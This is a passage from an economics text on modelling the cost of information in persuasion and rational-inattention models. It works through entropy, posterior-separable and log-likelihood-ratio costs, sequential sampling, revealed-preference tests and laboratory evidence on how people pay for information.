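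where the sum runs over all actions b, and Pr(a) is the overall probability of choosing a. Suppose a person earns 1 for correctly guessing which of two equally likely states holds, and κ is 0.5. She is right with probability e²/(1 + e²) = 0.88. If the reward doubles, she is right with probability 0.98.

The formula does not depend on how similar two states are. In Liang's example, national income per person is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 20,000 to 80,000. Finding out whether it is odd or even costs as much as finding out whether it is above or below 50,000. Equal costs are reasonable if the cost is the effort of absorbing a message that someone else has prepared, but not if it is the cost of measuring income.

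### The prosecutor pays for his investigation

Gentzkow and Kamenica apply entropy cost to the prosecutor example, writing the parameter as k instead of κ. They measure the fall in entropy for an imaginary observer who starts with a 0.5 probability of guilt, although the prosecutor and the judge start at 0.3. If they used the sender's own prior instead, the cost of the same drug trial would change whenever its sponsor learned something, and the ranking of two trials by cost could change too. A cost that depends on the prior makes sense for mental effort but not for laboratory expenses.

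With a fixed reference belief, we can still assign a cost to each posterior, because we can translate the judge's posterior into the observer's. If a report raises the judge's belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, it multiplies the odds of guilt by 7/3, so the same report raises the observer's belief from 0.5 to 0.7.

There is a slip in their formula, however. It weights the fall in entropy after each message by the probability of that message under the prior of 0.3, while their own definition of the cost uses its probability under the reference belief. The ratio of the two probabilities at a posterior μ is

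μ × 0.5/0.3 + (1 − μ) × 0.5/0.7

Multiplying by this ratio corrects the price, which still depends only on the posterior, so their main result holds.

With k = 2, a posterior of 0.5 has a price of 2 × 1.19 × (0.693 − 0.611) = 0.20, so a conviction there is worth 0.80 after the cost. A posterior of 0, which means certain innocence, has a price of 0.99, so the prosecutor no longer wants to prove anyone innocent. Gentzkow and Kamenica report that his best investigation gives the judge posteriors of 0.15 and 0.5, and that the conviction rate falls from 60 percent when information is free to 43 percent. With the corrected price, the posteriors are 0.13 and 0.5 and the conviction rate is 46 percent. In both cases some guilty defendants get "innocent" reports (about a quarter of them with the corrected price), whereas none do when information is free.

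They report that the prosecutor does not investigate at k = 10. With the corrected cost this is almost true, since his best investigation convicts fewer than one defendant in a hundred. A rare "guilty" report that raises the judge's belief in guilt to 0.5 is worth 1 to him and costs 0.098k, so he stops investigating once k exceeds about 10.2.

The judge is no worse off at any of these costs, because she convicts only when she is indifferent. In other cases the receiver loses when signals become more costly, for example if the sender shares her goals. But Gentzkow and Kamenica construct an example where she gains. The state has a horizontal and a vertical part, and the receiver cares much more about the horizontal part. When signals are free, the sender reveals the vertical part completely and nothing about the horizontal part. When signals have a small cost, his best signal includes some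 information about the horizontal part, and the receiver is better off. However, they also prove that if the best signal at each of two cost levels is unique, the one at the higher cost is never more informative in Blackwell's sense.

### Costs that depend only on the posterior mean

When payoffs depend only on the posterior mean, it is convenient if the cost does too. A posterior-mean separable cost has the form

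cost of a signal = c(prior mean) − average of c(posterior mean)

where c is concave. Mensch and Malik credit this class to Doron Ravid, Anne-Katrin Roesler and Balázs Szentes. The main example is a cost proportional to the expected reduction in variance, which is κ times the variance of the posterior means.

After subtracting this cost, we can still use Dworczak and Martini's price function, which gives an upper bound on the sender's payoff. For the seller whose buyer needs an expected quality of at least 2, with κ = 1, the net payoff at a posterior mean of x is −(x − 1.5)² if x is below 2, and 1 − (x − 1.5)² otherwise. The price function is the line x − 1.25, which touches this payoff at 1 and 2 and is never below it. The line's average over the prior is 0.25, so no signal can earn more. A signal that gives posterior means of 1 and 2 with equal probability earns 0.25, because the seller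 sells half the time and the signal costs 0.25. When information was free, he sold three quarters of the time. If κ is 4 or more, he reveals nothing.

The drawback is that every signal with the same posterior means has the same cost. The seller could use either the parity signal or the noisy signal here at a cost of 0.25, although their entropy costs are 0.69κ and 0.12κ respectively.

### Log-likelihood-ratio cost

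Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *The Cost of Information*, start from the idea that information should have a constant marginal cost, as many ordinary goods do in simple models. They impose four axioms:

- Signals that convey the same information have the same cost.
- The cost of two independent signals is the sum of their costs.
- A signal that works with probability α, and otherwise returns a blank, costs α times as much as one that always works.
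- The cost changes continuously with the signal, in a technical sense.

The axiom about independent signals implies the one about blanks if people can plan their own research. If the unreliable signal cost more than α times the reliable one, a person could buy the reliable one with probability α instead. If it cost less, she could keep buying the unreliable one until it worked, which takes 1/α attempts on average.

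The only costs that satisfy the axioms are

cost of a signal = Σ β(i, j) × D(i, j)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different states, and

D(i, j) = Σ Pr(message given i) × ln[Pr(message given i) / Pr(message given j)]

D(i, j) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average strength of the evidence for state i over state j when i is true. The modeller chooses the coefficients β(i, j), which measure how hard it is to tell state i from state j. For a doctor making a diagnosis, the coefficient might be larger for two viral infections than for a viral and a bacterial one.

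This cost does not depend on anyone's beliefs, but for a given prior we can rewrite it as a posterior-separable cost, so concavification still works. A signal that completely rules out a state has an infinite cost whenever the relevant coefficients are positive, so the prosecutor could not run the investigation he would choose if information were free, which sometimes proves innocence.

Pomatto and colleagues use repeated coin flips to show how their log-likelihood-ratio cost differs from entropy cost. A coin lands on one side 80 percent of the time, and each side is equally likely to be the favoured one. One flip lowers the entropy by 0.19 nats, and no number of flips can lower it by more than ln 2 = 0.69. A million flips therefore cost less than four times as much as one flip under entropy cost, but a million times as much under the log-likelihood-ratio cost. Pomatto and colleagues suggest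 that entropy cost suits the reader of a newspaper, who has to process the information, and that their cost suits the publisher, who has to produce it.

When the states are n numbers on a line, two further assumptions determine the coefficients up to a constant. The difficulty of telling two states apart must depend only on the distance between them, and the cost of a measurement with standard normal error must not depend on which states are possible. Then

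β(i, j) = κ / [n(n − 1)(i − j)²]

and the cost of any normally distributed measurement is proportional to its precision, which is one over the variance of its error.

The table applies three costs to the running example, with κ = 1. One signal reports whether the quality is odd or even, and another reports whether it is in the lower pair (0 and 1) or the upper pair (2 and 3). Both are wrong 5 percent of the time, because the log-likelihood-ratio cost would be infinite for signals without errors. The three costs have different units, so only comparisons within a column make sense.

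| Signal | Entropy cost | Variance reduction | Log-likelihood-ratio cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odd or even, 5% errors | 0.49 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| Lower or upper pair, 5% errors | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Noisy signal | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The odd-or-even report costs the same as the lower-or-upper report under entropy cost, a quarter as much under variance reduction, and almost twice as much under the log-likelihood-ratio cost. Its cost is low under variance reduction because it reveals little about average quality, and high under the log-likelihood-ratio cost because it has to separate every quality from its neighbours. If an inspector has to measure quality with an instrument, only the log-likelihood-ratio cost ranks the two reports plausibly.

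The choice of cost function also affects predicted behaviour. Suppose a person sees 100 red and blue dots and earns a reward for saying which colour is more common. Under the entropy cost, if all possible numbers of blue dots are equally likely, she is as likely to be right when there are 51 blue dots as when there are 99. Under the log-likelihood-ratio cost, she makes more mistakes when the numbers of red and blue dots are close, and the probability that she answers "blue" rises smoothly with the number of blue dots. Pomatto and colleagues point out that this matters for models of bank runs and currency attacks. A related model by Stephen Morris and Ming Yang has a single equilibrium if choice probabilities vary continuously with the state and several if they do not.

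### The f-information class

Bloedel and colleagues define a broader class, which they call f-information. The cost of a signal is

minimum over α of Σ α(s) × f(Pr(s given state 1)/α(s), …, Pr(s given state n)/α(s))

where the sum runs over messages s, f is a convex function that is never negative and is zero when all its arguments are 1, and α is a single distribution over messages. The minimisation finds the α that best represents the message distributions of all the states together, and the cost measures how far those distributions are from it. They compare α to the mean of a list of numbers and the cost to the variance. Every f-information cost is at least as high for a more informative signal, and zero for an uninformative one.

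Entropy cost and all other posterior-separable costs are special cases. Another special case, Csiszár information, adds up a function φ of each ratio, weighted by the prior. Entropy cost is the only cost that belongs to both classes.

For example, with φ(t) = (t − 1)² and two equally likely states, a test that is right with probability p costs κ(2p − 1)². A person who earns r for a correct guess chooses p = 1/2 + r/(8κ), so her accuracy rises linearly with the reward until it reaches 100 percent at r = 4κ. Under entropy cost she would never be certain, however large the reward.

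This function doesn't assign a fixed cost to each posterior. With κ = 1, a test that always reveals the state costs 1. A test that reveals the state half the time and otherwise reveals nothing costs 0.46, whereas any posterior-separable function would make it cost exactly half as much as the first test. A modeller therefore can't subtract a cost from the payoff at each posterior and concavify. Bloedel and colleagues instead solve a smaller problem for α and the shadow value of each state, then calculate the choice probabilities from a formula like the one for entropy cost.

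Their class also includes nested Shannon entropy, a posterior-separable cost that addresses the problem of similar states. The modeller sorts the states into groups with similar attributes. The person first learns which group contains the true state and then learns about the states within that group.

### Costs derived from sampling

A modeller can derive the cost of information from a description of how someone gathers evidence, instead of choosing a formula. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two equally likely states holds. She can buy labels that are each right with probability 0.75, and she stops when one answer is ahead by two labels. Each label multiplies the odds by 3 in favour of the answer it supports, so when she stops the odds are 9 to 1 and she is right 90 percent of the time. The correct answer's lead grows by an average of half a label per purchase, and averages 0.9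 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 labels when she stops. She therefore buys 3.2 labels on average.

For any required lead, if she ends up being right with probability P, the expected number of labels is

(2P − 1) ln[P/(1 − P)] / (0.5 × ln 3)

Apart from a common constant, the numerator is the log-likelihood-ratio cost of a single test with accuracy P, and the denominator is the cost of one label. So buying labels one at a time at a constant price leads to the log-likelihood-ratio cost.

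*The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information Costs* (Morris and Strack, 2019) proves a general result for Wald's 1945 model of sequential sampling. With two states, a person who chooses when to stop sampling can achieve any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, and the expected cost equals the expected change in the log-likelihood ratio. With more than two states, some of these distributions cannot be achieved, but a similar formula gives the cost of the others.

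Other models let the person choose what to observe at each step. Zhong's *The Indirect Cost of Information* (2018) starts with a direct cost for each piece of information and finds the minimum cost of reaching a given distribution of posteriors. This minimum cost is uniformly posterior-separable if and only if gathering information in many tiny steps costs no more than getting it all from one signal. In later work, Bloedel and Zhong study costs that people cannot reduce by splitting up their learning differently. Uniformly posterior-separable costs have this property, which gives a modeller reason to prefer them if she believes people can divide their research freely, but not if her sender must pay for one large trial.

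Li and Liu (2026), in *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling*, study a researcher who can only repeat one given experiment. If she needs many independent copies of some target signal, and each run of the experiment costs c, her cost per copy approaches

c × Σ Pr(i) × [the largest value, over other states j, of D(i, j) for the target / D(i, j) for the experiment]

where the sum runs over states i. In each state, the alternative that is hardest to rule out determines how many runs she needs. With two states, this is a log-likelihood-ratio cost whose coefficients are proportional to the prior. In Pomatto and colleagues' version, the coefficients stay the same when the prior changes. With three or more states, producing two signals together can be cheaper than producing them separately, because evidence that is left over from one can help with the other. This violates the axiom that the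 costs of independent signals add up.

The ability to stop early can also change which source of information is better. Li and Liu compare the crowd labels described above with labels from a pool that includes experts. A label from the pool with experts is blank 90 percent of the time and otherwise right with probability 0.999. The table shows the probability of a wrong final answer.

| Purchase | Crowd | Expert pool |
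| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 20 labels | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| 20 labels on average, free to stop | 0.0017% | 0.0005% |

If a researcher buys exactly 20 labels from the expert pool, there is a 12 percent chance that all of them are blank and she has to guess. If she can keep buying, blanks only cause delay, and the pools can be compared by their average evidence per label, which is 0.69 for the expert pool and 0.55 for the crowd.

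### When a little information is worth nothing

In 1984, Stiglitz and Roy Radner showed that under certain conditions the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. Suppose the state is −1 or 1 with equal odds, and a person guesses a number and loses the square of her error. She can buy a test that is right with probability 1/2 + θ. Her best guess is then 2θ or −2θ, and the test reduces her expected loss by 4θ². If the test costs cθ, a slightly informative one is never worth buying, because 4θ² is less than cθ when θ is small. She buys a perfect test if c is below 2 and nothing if c is above 2, so a tiny change in the price can switch her from one to the other.

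Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain that the result requires the probabilities of the messages to change smoothly as the signal starts to become informative. The person's best action must also change continuously, starting from an action that is the same after every message. A slightly informative signal then changes her action only slightly, which has no first-order effect on her payoff because the old action was already optimal. The change in the message probabilities has no first-order effect either, because she takes almost the same action after every message.

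The result can fail if either condition does:

- In the guessing problem, suppose the person buys a test that reveals the state with probability θ and otherwise returns a blank. The value is now θ instead of 4θ², so the first unit is worth as much as any other. The posterior after an informative message jumps straight to certainty, however small θ is.
- Suppose instead that the person is exactly indifferent between several actions at the prior. Slight evidence can then make her switch to a very different action, and its marginal value can be positive.

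If there are finitely many actions and one is strictly best at the prior, weak evidence that can't change the decision has no value. But this depends on which signals are available. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) measures the amount of information by a posterior-separable cost and lets the person choose the best signal for each amount. The value of information is then concave in its amount, and the first unit has a positive marginal value if the decision is not trivial.

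To see why, take the best signals of two sizes and use each with probability one half. The mixture has the average size and the average value, and the best signal of that size is at least as good. Someone limited to a very small signal should therefore choose a small chance of strong evidence over weak evidence for certain. When k is just below 10.2, the prosecutor does this by making "guilty" reports that are very rare but strong enough to convict. As k rises, his conviction rate falls smoothly to zero. Whitmeyer also shows that the result reverses if someone chooses the least useful signal of each size. The first units of information are then worthless at almost every prior.

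Chade and Schlee consider the objection that the result depends only on the units of information, and prove that relabelling the units can't remove the problem if each signal's value and cost stay the same. In the guessing problem, we could measure the test by θ², which makes its value a straight line, but the cost cθ would then rise steeply at first and the person would still buy everything or nothing. Changing the cost itself does make a difference. An entropy cost is about 2θ²κ when θ is small. The value per nat is then 2 for the weakest tests and falls to 1.44 for a perfect one, so the person buys a little information when κ is just below 2.

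Normally distributed measurements often avoid the problem too. If the state has a normal prior with variance 1, a measurement with precision θ reduces the expected squared error by θ/(1 + θ). The first unit of precision reduces it by 0.5 and the second by another 0.17. If precision θ costs κθ, she buys 1/√κ − 1 units when κ is below 1 and none otherwise, so her demand falls smoothly to zero as κ rises. Chade and Schlee warn against relying on this in general and give an example with a quadratic payoff in which each additional observation is worth more than the last.

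## Checking whether the assumed cost is right

A cost function can make a model easy to solve but misstate the cost of information. A modeller can check it in four ways, three with pencil and paper and one with data on people's choices.

### Do signals with equal posterior means cost the same?

Under the entropy cost, the parity signal costs almost six times as much as the noisy signal, although both give posterior means of 1 and 2 with equal probability.

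Neither signal produces those means at the lowest cost. Under the lowest-cost signal, the log odds of "low" fall by the same amount, about 0.91, with each extra unit of quality, and the cost is 0.11 nats. The table compares the three signals, with κ = 1.

| Signal | "Low" at quality 0 | at 1 | at 2 | at 3 | Entropy cost | Variance-reduction cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
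| Noisy | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Cheapest | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

A sender who cares only about the mean would never choose the parity signal, so a modeller might ignore it and assign each distribution of posterior means the cost of the cheapest signal that produces it. The running example shows that the resulting costs are still not posterior-mean separable.

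Suppose a signal reveals qualities 0 and 3 and reports 1 and 2 as "middle". Its posterior means are 0 and 3 with probability 1/4 each, and 1.5 with probability 1/2. Full information differs only in replacing the 1.5 with a 1 or a 2. Under a posterior-mean separable cost, we can assign zero cost to a message that leaves the mean at 1.5. Full information should then cost as much as the first signal plus half the cost of a signal with means of 1 and 2. With the entropy cost, that sum is 1.04 + 0.05 = 1.09 nats, but full information actually costs 1.39. The sum is too low because full information must distinguish quality 1 from quality 2 with certainty, while the low-cost signal with means of 1 and 2 only shifts the odds between them.

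Mensch and Malik note that posterior-mean separable costs are convenient in models of financial markets and auctions, where people are often risk-neutral. But risk neutrality is no reason to think that two investigations cost the same whenever they lead to the same average estimate.

### Does the price depend on the prior?

Suppose a test for a disease is right 90 percent of the time for both sick and healthy patients. The entropy cost of the test is 0.37 nats if half of the patients are sick, but 0.02 nats if one in a hundred is sick. The laboratory runs the same test and charges the same price in both cases.

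No laboratory could charge according to the entropy cost. Its expected bill is the average of what it bills sick and healthy patients, weighted by the probability of each. The entropy cost of any test is zero when the patient is certainly sick or certainly healthy, because nothing is left to learn. A laboratory that charged this way would therefore bill nothing for either kind of patient, and the test would be free at every prior.

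The prior can also change which of two tests costs more. Suppose one test confirms illness in half of the sick patients and is otherwise blank, while another clears half of the healthy patients and is otherwise blank. If one patient in ten is sick, the first test costs 0.13 nats and the second 0.06. If nine in ten are sick, the first costs 0.06 nats and the second 0.13.

*Experimental Cost of Information* (Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2022) shows that in many cases of interest a cost based on posteriors is inconsistent with a model in which people pay for experiments. According to the paper, this inconsistency causes some known difficulties in applying such costs to games, where the players' beliefs depend on what the model predicts. For example, suppose a buyer is certain that a seller will deliver quality 3. Under the entropy cost, even a thorough inspection of the item is free, and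 if she is almost certain, it is almost free. So how easily she would catch a seller who cheats depends on how sure she was that he would deliver quality 3.

Denti and colleagues recommend making the cost depend on the experiment and not on the prior. Two of the costs described earlier do this. The log-likelihood-ratio cost of the 90 percent test is 3.52 at every prior if both coefficients are 1. Gentzkow and Kamenica's cost, the fall in entropy from a fixed reference belief, is 0.37 nats for the same test at every prior if the reference belief is 0.5.

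The entropy cost is easier to defend when the scarce resource is attention. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) notes that the fall in entropy is related to the flow of information a person needs, assuming messages are coded as efficiently as possible. A doctor who reads test results for a rare disease can skim, because about 89 in 100 are negative. If half of her patients were sick, she would have to read every result carefully.

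Caplin and colleagues also point out that a modeller has to choose whether the cost of a posterior or the cost of an experiment stays the same as the prior changes. If the cost of reaching each posterior is the same at every prior, the cost of a given experiment must change with the prior. For a drug trial, a model should fix the cost of the experiment, as Gentzkow and Kamenica do. When the cost is a reader's effort, fixing the cost of the posterior is at least plausible, and a laboratory experiment described below tests whether people behave that way.

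### Does each posterior have its own price?

Gentzkow and Kamenica's sum of a signal's accuracies in two states, the earlier example of a cost without such prices, also assigns a positive cost to uninformative signals. A signal that always reports the same state has accuracy 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so it costs 1 although it gives the receiver no information.

To repair this cost, a modeller can relabel the messages, if necessary, so that the two accuracies add up to at least 1, and then subtract 1 from the sum. The result is posterior-separable. With a reference belief of 0.5, a posterior μ costs |2μ − 1|, so a test that is right 90 percent of the time in both states produces posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9 and costs 0.8. A modeller who meets an unfamiliar cost should therefore check whether an uninformative signal costs zero and whether relabelling the messages changes the cost.

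Other failures go deeper. As with Csiszár information, an unreliable test exposes them, because under a posterior-separable cost a machine that works half the time and otherwise returns a blank must cost exactly half as much as one that always works. Several plausible costs break this rule:

- A laboratory with a set-up fee charges the fee whether or not the result is blank, so the unreliable machine costs more than half as much.
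- A person with a fixed capacity for attention learns for free up to some limit and cannot go beyond it, so the unreliable machine may cost nothing while the reliable one is out of reach.
- If the cost is the fall in entropy raised to a power above 1, the unreliable machine costs less than half as much.

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, fitted a cost of the last kind to the choices of people looking at coloured balls and estimated a power of 4.23. At that power, the unreliable machine costs 5 percent as much as the reliable one. Someone who could keep using it until it worked would need two attempts on average and get the same information at about a tenth of the cost. The power cost therefore makes sense only if people can't split their learning into repeated attempts like this.

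If information costs κI^σ, where I is the fall in entropy and σ is above 1, the best signal is also the best one under an ordinary entropy cost with a price of σκI^(σ−1) per nat. A modeller can therefore solve the ordinary problem at several prices, note the fall in entropy at each, and keep the price that equals σκI^(σ−1). With a set-up fee, the modeller only needs to solve the problem without the fee, then check whether the result minus the fee is better than learning nothing.

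With separable costs, any posterior also adds little to the average cost if the message that produces it is rare enough. A modeller should check whether this makes sense in the application. *Belief Aggregation Under Costly Information* (Mudekereza, 2026) models experts who have a limited capacity to gather information. A limit on their average cost would not rule out any belief, so the paper limits the cost of each posterior instead.

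### What choices reveal about the cost

An analyst who can't observe the cost of information directly can try to infer it from behaviour, using the same kind of data as Mensch's test for persuasion.

Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, developed a test of whether any cost function could explain such data. The test has two conditions. "No improving action switches" requires each action to be the best one given the person's average belief when she chooses it, which is also the first condition of Mensch's test. "No improving attention cycles" requires that she could not have earned more in total by swapping her signals between problems.

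Suppose a person guesses which of two equally likely states holds. She is right 75 percent of the time when the reward for a correct guess is 5, and 67 percent of the time when it is 95. Her expected rewards total 0.75 × 5 + 0.67 × 95 = 67.4. If she had swapped the two signals, the total would have been 0.67 × 5 + 0.75 × 95 = 74.6. Her total cost would have been the same because she would have used the same two signals, so no cost function can explain her choices.

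Mensch and Malik describe the stronger condition that posterior separability requires, "no improving posterior cycles", from Denti (2022), *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*. If each posterior has its own cost, a person can exchange individual posteriors between problems without changing her total cost, as long as the posteriors in each problem still average to the prior. None of these exchanges should raise her total payoff.

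The next example passes Caplin and Dean's test but fails Denti's. In problem A, a person guesses which of two equally likely states is true and earns 1 if she is right. In problem B, she earns 0.8 for a correct guess, or she can take a certain 0.6 instead of guessing. Her choices show that in A she is always 80 percent sure when she guesses. In B, she thinks the states are equally likely half the time and takes the certain payment. The other half of the time, she is 90 percent sure and guesses.

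| What she uses | Payoff in A | Payoff in B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her own signals | 0.80 | 0.66 | 1.46 |
| The two signals swapped | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.34 |
| The 90 percent beliefs moved to A, in exchange for 80 percent beliefs | 0.85 | 0.62 | 1.47 |

Swapping the whole signals between the two problems would lower her payoff, so some cost function can explain her choices. But moving only the 90 percent posteriors would raise her payoff by 0.01. This move doesn't change how often each posterior occurs across the two problems, so her total cost would stay the same if it were posterior-separable. No posterior-separable cost can therefore explain her choices.

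Mensch and Malik's own condition, "no improving posterior-mean cycles", applies to people whose payoffs depend only on the mean. The analyst can exchange posterior means between problems. Each problem's means must still average to the prior mean, but the underlying beliefs no longer have to average to the prior state by state. This allows more exchanges, so the data are more likely to fail the condition. An exchange must still leave each problem with a distribution of means that a signal could produce, so it can't raise a curve that already touches the full-information curve. Together with the condition on actions, this condition determines whether a posterior-mean separable cost could explain the data.

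These tests can only narrow the cost down to a class of functions. To single out the entropy cost, Caplin and colleagues add a condition called invariance under compression. Under this condition, splitting a state into several states with the same payoffs, or merging such states, doesn't change a person's behaviour. They prove that the entropy cost is the only posterior-separable cost with this property. An experiment in which people behave differently in two states with the same payoffs therefore rejects the entropy cost, whatever the value of κ.

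### Choices between menus

Another way to get evidence about the cost is to ask people, before they start learning, which set of options they would like to have. de Oliveira and Mensch (2026), in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, give two conditions on these choices. If a person weighs the value of information against its cost, their choices satisfy both conditions exactly when the cost is posterior-separable and meets a mild smoothness requirement. All the commonly used posterior-separable costs meet this requirement, including the entropy, log-likelihood-ratio and variance costs.

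The condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns two overlapping menus. If a person is indifferent between the first menu, the second menu and just the options they share, she must also be indifferent between any of these and the two menus combined, because extra options that add no value separately are assumed to add none together.

A fixed fee violates this. Suppose a perfect test costs 0.3 and a person can always do nothing, for a payoff of 0. A bet on state 1 pays 0.5 if she is right and loses 0.5 if she is wrong. If only this bet is available, the test would raise her average payoff by 0.25, so she doesn't buy it and the bet is worth nothing to her. The same is true of a bet on state 2. If both bets are available, the test raises her average payoff by 0.5 and she buys it.

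The other condition, ignorance equivalence, requires that for every menu there is a single option that is exactly as good as the menu and does not improve it when added. Take again the person who earns 1 for guessing correctly between two equally likely states and has an entropy cost with κ = 0.5. Her expected payoff, net of the cost of information, is 0.717. A guaranteed payment of 0.717 is as good as the guessing game, and she gains nothing from having it as a third choice.

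Under the power cost, she would gain from having both options. She could learn nothing and take the certain payment half the time, and use her old signal the other half. This would cut her cost by more than half, because the cost rises more than proportionally with the amount of information. An experimenter can therefore test separability without estimating anyone's beliefs. The experimenter finds the certain payment that a person values as much as a game, then checks whether she would pay extra for a game that includes both.

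### What people do in the laboratory

Dean and Neligh ran four experiments with students at New York University and Columbia University. In each round, a student saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and chose between options whose payoffs depended on the number of red balls. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could get every answer right. Students repeated each problem 50 to 75 times, enough to estimate how often each student chose each option in each state. In the first two experiments, students earned points, each worth a 1 percent chance of a cash prize, so under expected utility theory a student's payoff is proportional to points.

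The first experiment, with 28 students, tested whether people choose what to learn at all. The screen showed either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal odds. Option a always paid 50 points. Option b paid slightly more than a with 51 red balls (52 or 55 points) and less with 49 (30 or 40 points), so students had little reason to look closely. The experimenters then added option c, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. When the screen showed 51 red balls, students chose b 56 percent of the time, up from 28 percent before c was added.

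If people had random tastes, or a fixed amount of noise in their perception, adding an option could never make another option more popular. But adding c can make b more popular among students who decide how hard to look, because c gives them a reason to find out the number, and those who find that it is 51 choose b.

In the second experiment, 52 students guessed whether there were 49 or 51 red balls and could earn 5, 40, 70 or 95 points for a correct guess. Their average accuracy rose from 67 percent at the lowest reward to 75 percent at the highest, and 81 percent of them showed no significant violation of either of Caplin and Dean's conditions. So some cost function can explain most students' choices, although with two states and two options the conditions require only that accuracy not fall as the reward rises and that students do no worse than chance.

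We can use the averages to put bounds on the cost. Students did not raise their accuracy from 67 to 75 percent when the reward was 5 points, which would have earned them another 0.4 points on average. They did when the reward was 95 points, which earned them another 7.6. So the extra accuracy cost them between 0.4 and 7.6 points. Including the two middle rewards narrows the range to between 2.6 and 5.0.

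The entropy cost fits this experiment poorly. Under this cost, the logarithm of the odds of a correct guess equals the reward divided by κ. The 67 percent accuracy at 5 points implies that κ is about 7, in which case almost every guess at 95 points should have been right. Accuracy at 95 points was 75 percent, which implies that κ is about 86.

Averaging over people with different costs could produce a slow response like this even if the entropy cost were right for each of them. Dean and Neligh therefore also compared each student's accuracy at pairs of rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the entropy cost predicts, and in 8 it rose significantly faster.

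The third experiment changed the prior to test whether the cost of a posterior stays the same. If it does, a student who ends up 70 percent sure of whichever answer she gives at a prior of 0.5 should also end up 70 percent sure at a prior of 0.6, and only the frequency of each answer should change. At a prior of 0.75, she should always give the more likely answer without looking.

The 54 students only partly followed this pattern. The table shows how many always gave the likelier answer, split by whether their beliefs at the prior of 0.5 implied that they should.

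| Prior | Should have stopped looking | Should have kept looking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 35% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 27% | 7% |
| 0.85 | 29% | 13% |

Students who should have stopped looking were more likely to stop, but most kept looking. Dean and Neligh regard these success rates as a lower bound, since some screens may have been easier than others and tempted students to look. Among students who clearly should have kept looking, beliefs differed significantly from those at the prior of 0.5 in one of six comparisons. But this group had only 28, 10 and 8 students at the three priors, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

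The fourth experiment tested invariance under compression. The number of red balls had between 8 and 20 possible values, spread around 50, and 23 students earned $10 for saying which side of the cutoff it was on. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with each ball further from 50, whereas the entropy cost predicts the same accuracy for every number on one side, as in the earlier example with red and blue dots. Dewan and Neligh found the same kind of violation in a different perceptual task.

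Dean and Neligh then compared cost functions that might repair these failures. A neighbourhood cost adds a cost for telling adjacent numbers apart. Generalised entropy has an extra parameter that lets accuracy respond more slowly to rewards, and it is still posterior-separable. The power cost also allows this slower response but is not posterior-separable. The table shows the Akaike information criterion, which measures misfit and penalises extra parameters, so lower is better.

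| Cost function | Rewards (experiment 2) | Distance (experiment 4) | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy | 372 | 479 | 1,681 |
| Entropy with neighbourhoods | 372 | 313 | 1,675 |
| Power of entropy, with neighbourhoods | 41 | 315 | 647 |
| Generalised entropy, with neighbourhoods | 42 | 315 | 624 |

Each change fixes a different problem, and a model needs both to describe the two experiments together. In the published version, Dean and Neligh (2023) also conclude that the best fit comes from a generalisation that allows a more flexible response to rewards and allows some states to be harder to distinguish than others.

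Dewan and Neligh (2020), in *Estimating information cost functions in models of rational inattention*, varied the reward much more finely. Each of 81 people at Columbia counted dots on 100 screens, with a different reward for each screen, from 1 to 100 points. Each screen had between 38 and 42 dots, so there were five possible answers. This helps to distinguish between cost functions, because some predict similarly shaped responses to the reward when there are two possible answers but differently shaped ones when there are five.

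Of the 81 people, 70 behaved in a way that some cost function could explain. But 28 of these 70 did not respond measurably to the reward, and a person who never responds passes the test automatically. For the other 42, Dewan and Neligh looked for the cost function that best fitted each person's accuracy at each reward:

- The entropy cost fitted best for 19 people.
- A fixed cost, with one jump in accuracy at some reward, fitted best for 10.
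- Tsallis entropy, a generalisation of Shannon entropy with one more parameter, fitted best for 7.
- A cost proportional to the precision of a normally distributed measurement fitted best for 6.

The entropy cost does better in this experiment than in Dean and Neligh's, but most of the gap comes from how inattentive students are counted. When Dean and Neligh fitted each student separately in the reward experiment, the entropy cost fit best for 29 percent of them, and another 29 percent were best described as paying no attention. If we leave out the inattentive students, the entropy cost fit best for about 41 percent, compared with 45 percent in Dewan and Neligh's study. In both studies, it describes a large minority of the people who respond to rewards.

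The fixed cost matters for anyone who plans to concavify, because it is not posterior-separable. Dewan and Neligh also tested directly for a jump in accuracy and could not rule one out for 29 of the 42 responsive people. Their test assumes a jump unless there is strong evidence against it, so 29 is probably too high. The 10 people whom a fixed cost fits best are a more cautious estimate.

The evidence for separability is therefore mixed. Denti applied his test to experimental data and found separability compelling in some situations but not in others, for which he proposed a more general cost. Mudekereza cites Dean and Neligh's experiments as one reason for using a uniformly posterior-separable cost, and the cost that best fitted their second and fourth experiments together is in that class. But the power cost fitted almost as well, and in the experiment that varied the prior, it best described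 43 percent of the students, more than any other cost did.

These experiments all measure the effort of looking at a screen. They are useful for modelling a buyer who skims a report, but they are little help in estimating what a prosecutor pays for a DNA test or a company pays for a drug trial. For tests and trials like these, a modeller can ask for price lists and check whether the price depends on the number of samples, the accuracy required and the chance of an inconclusive result.

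## Designing insurance contracts that separate high risks from low risks

In their 1976 model, Rothschild and Stiglitz assume that insurers cannot buy the information customers have about their own risk, and have to infer it from the contracts customers choose.

### Contracts and zero-profit lines

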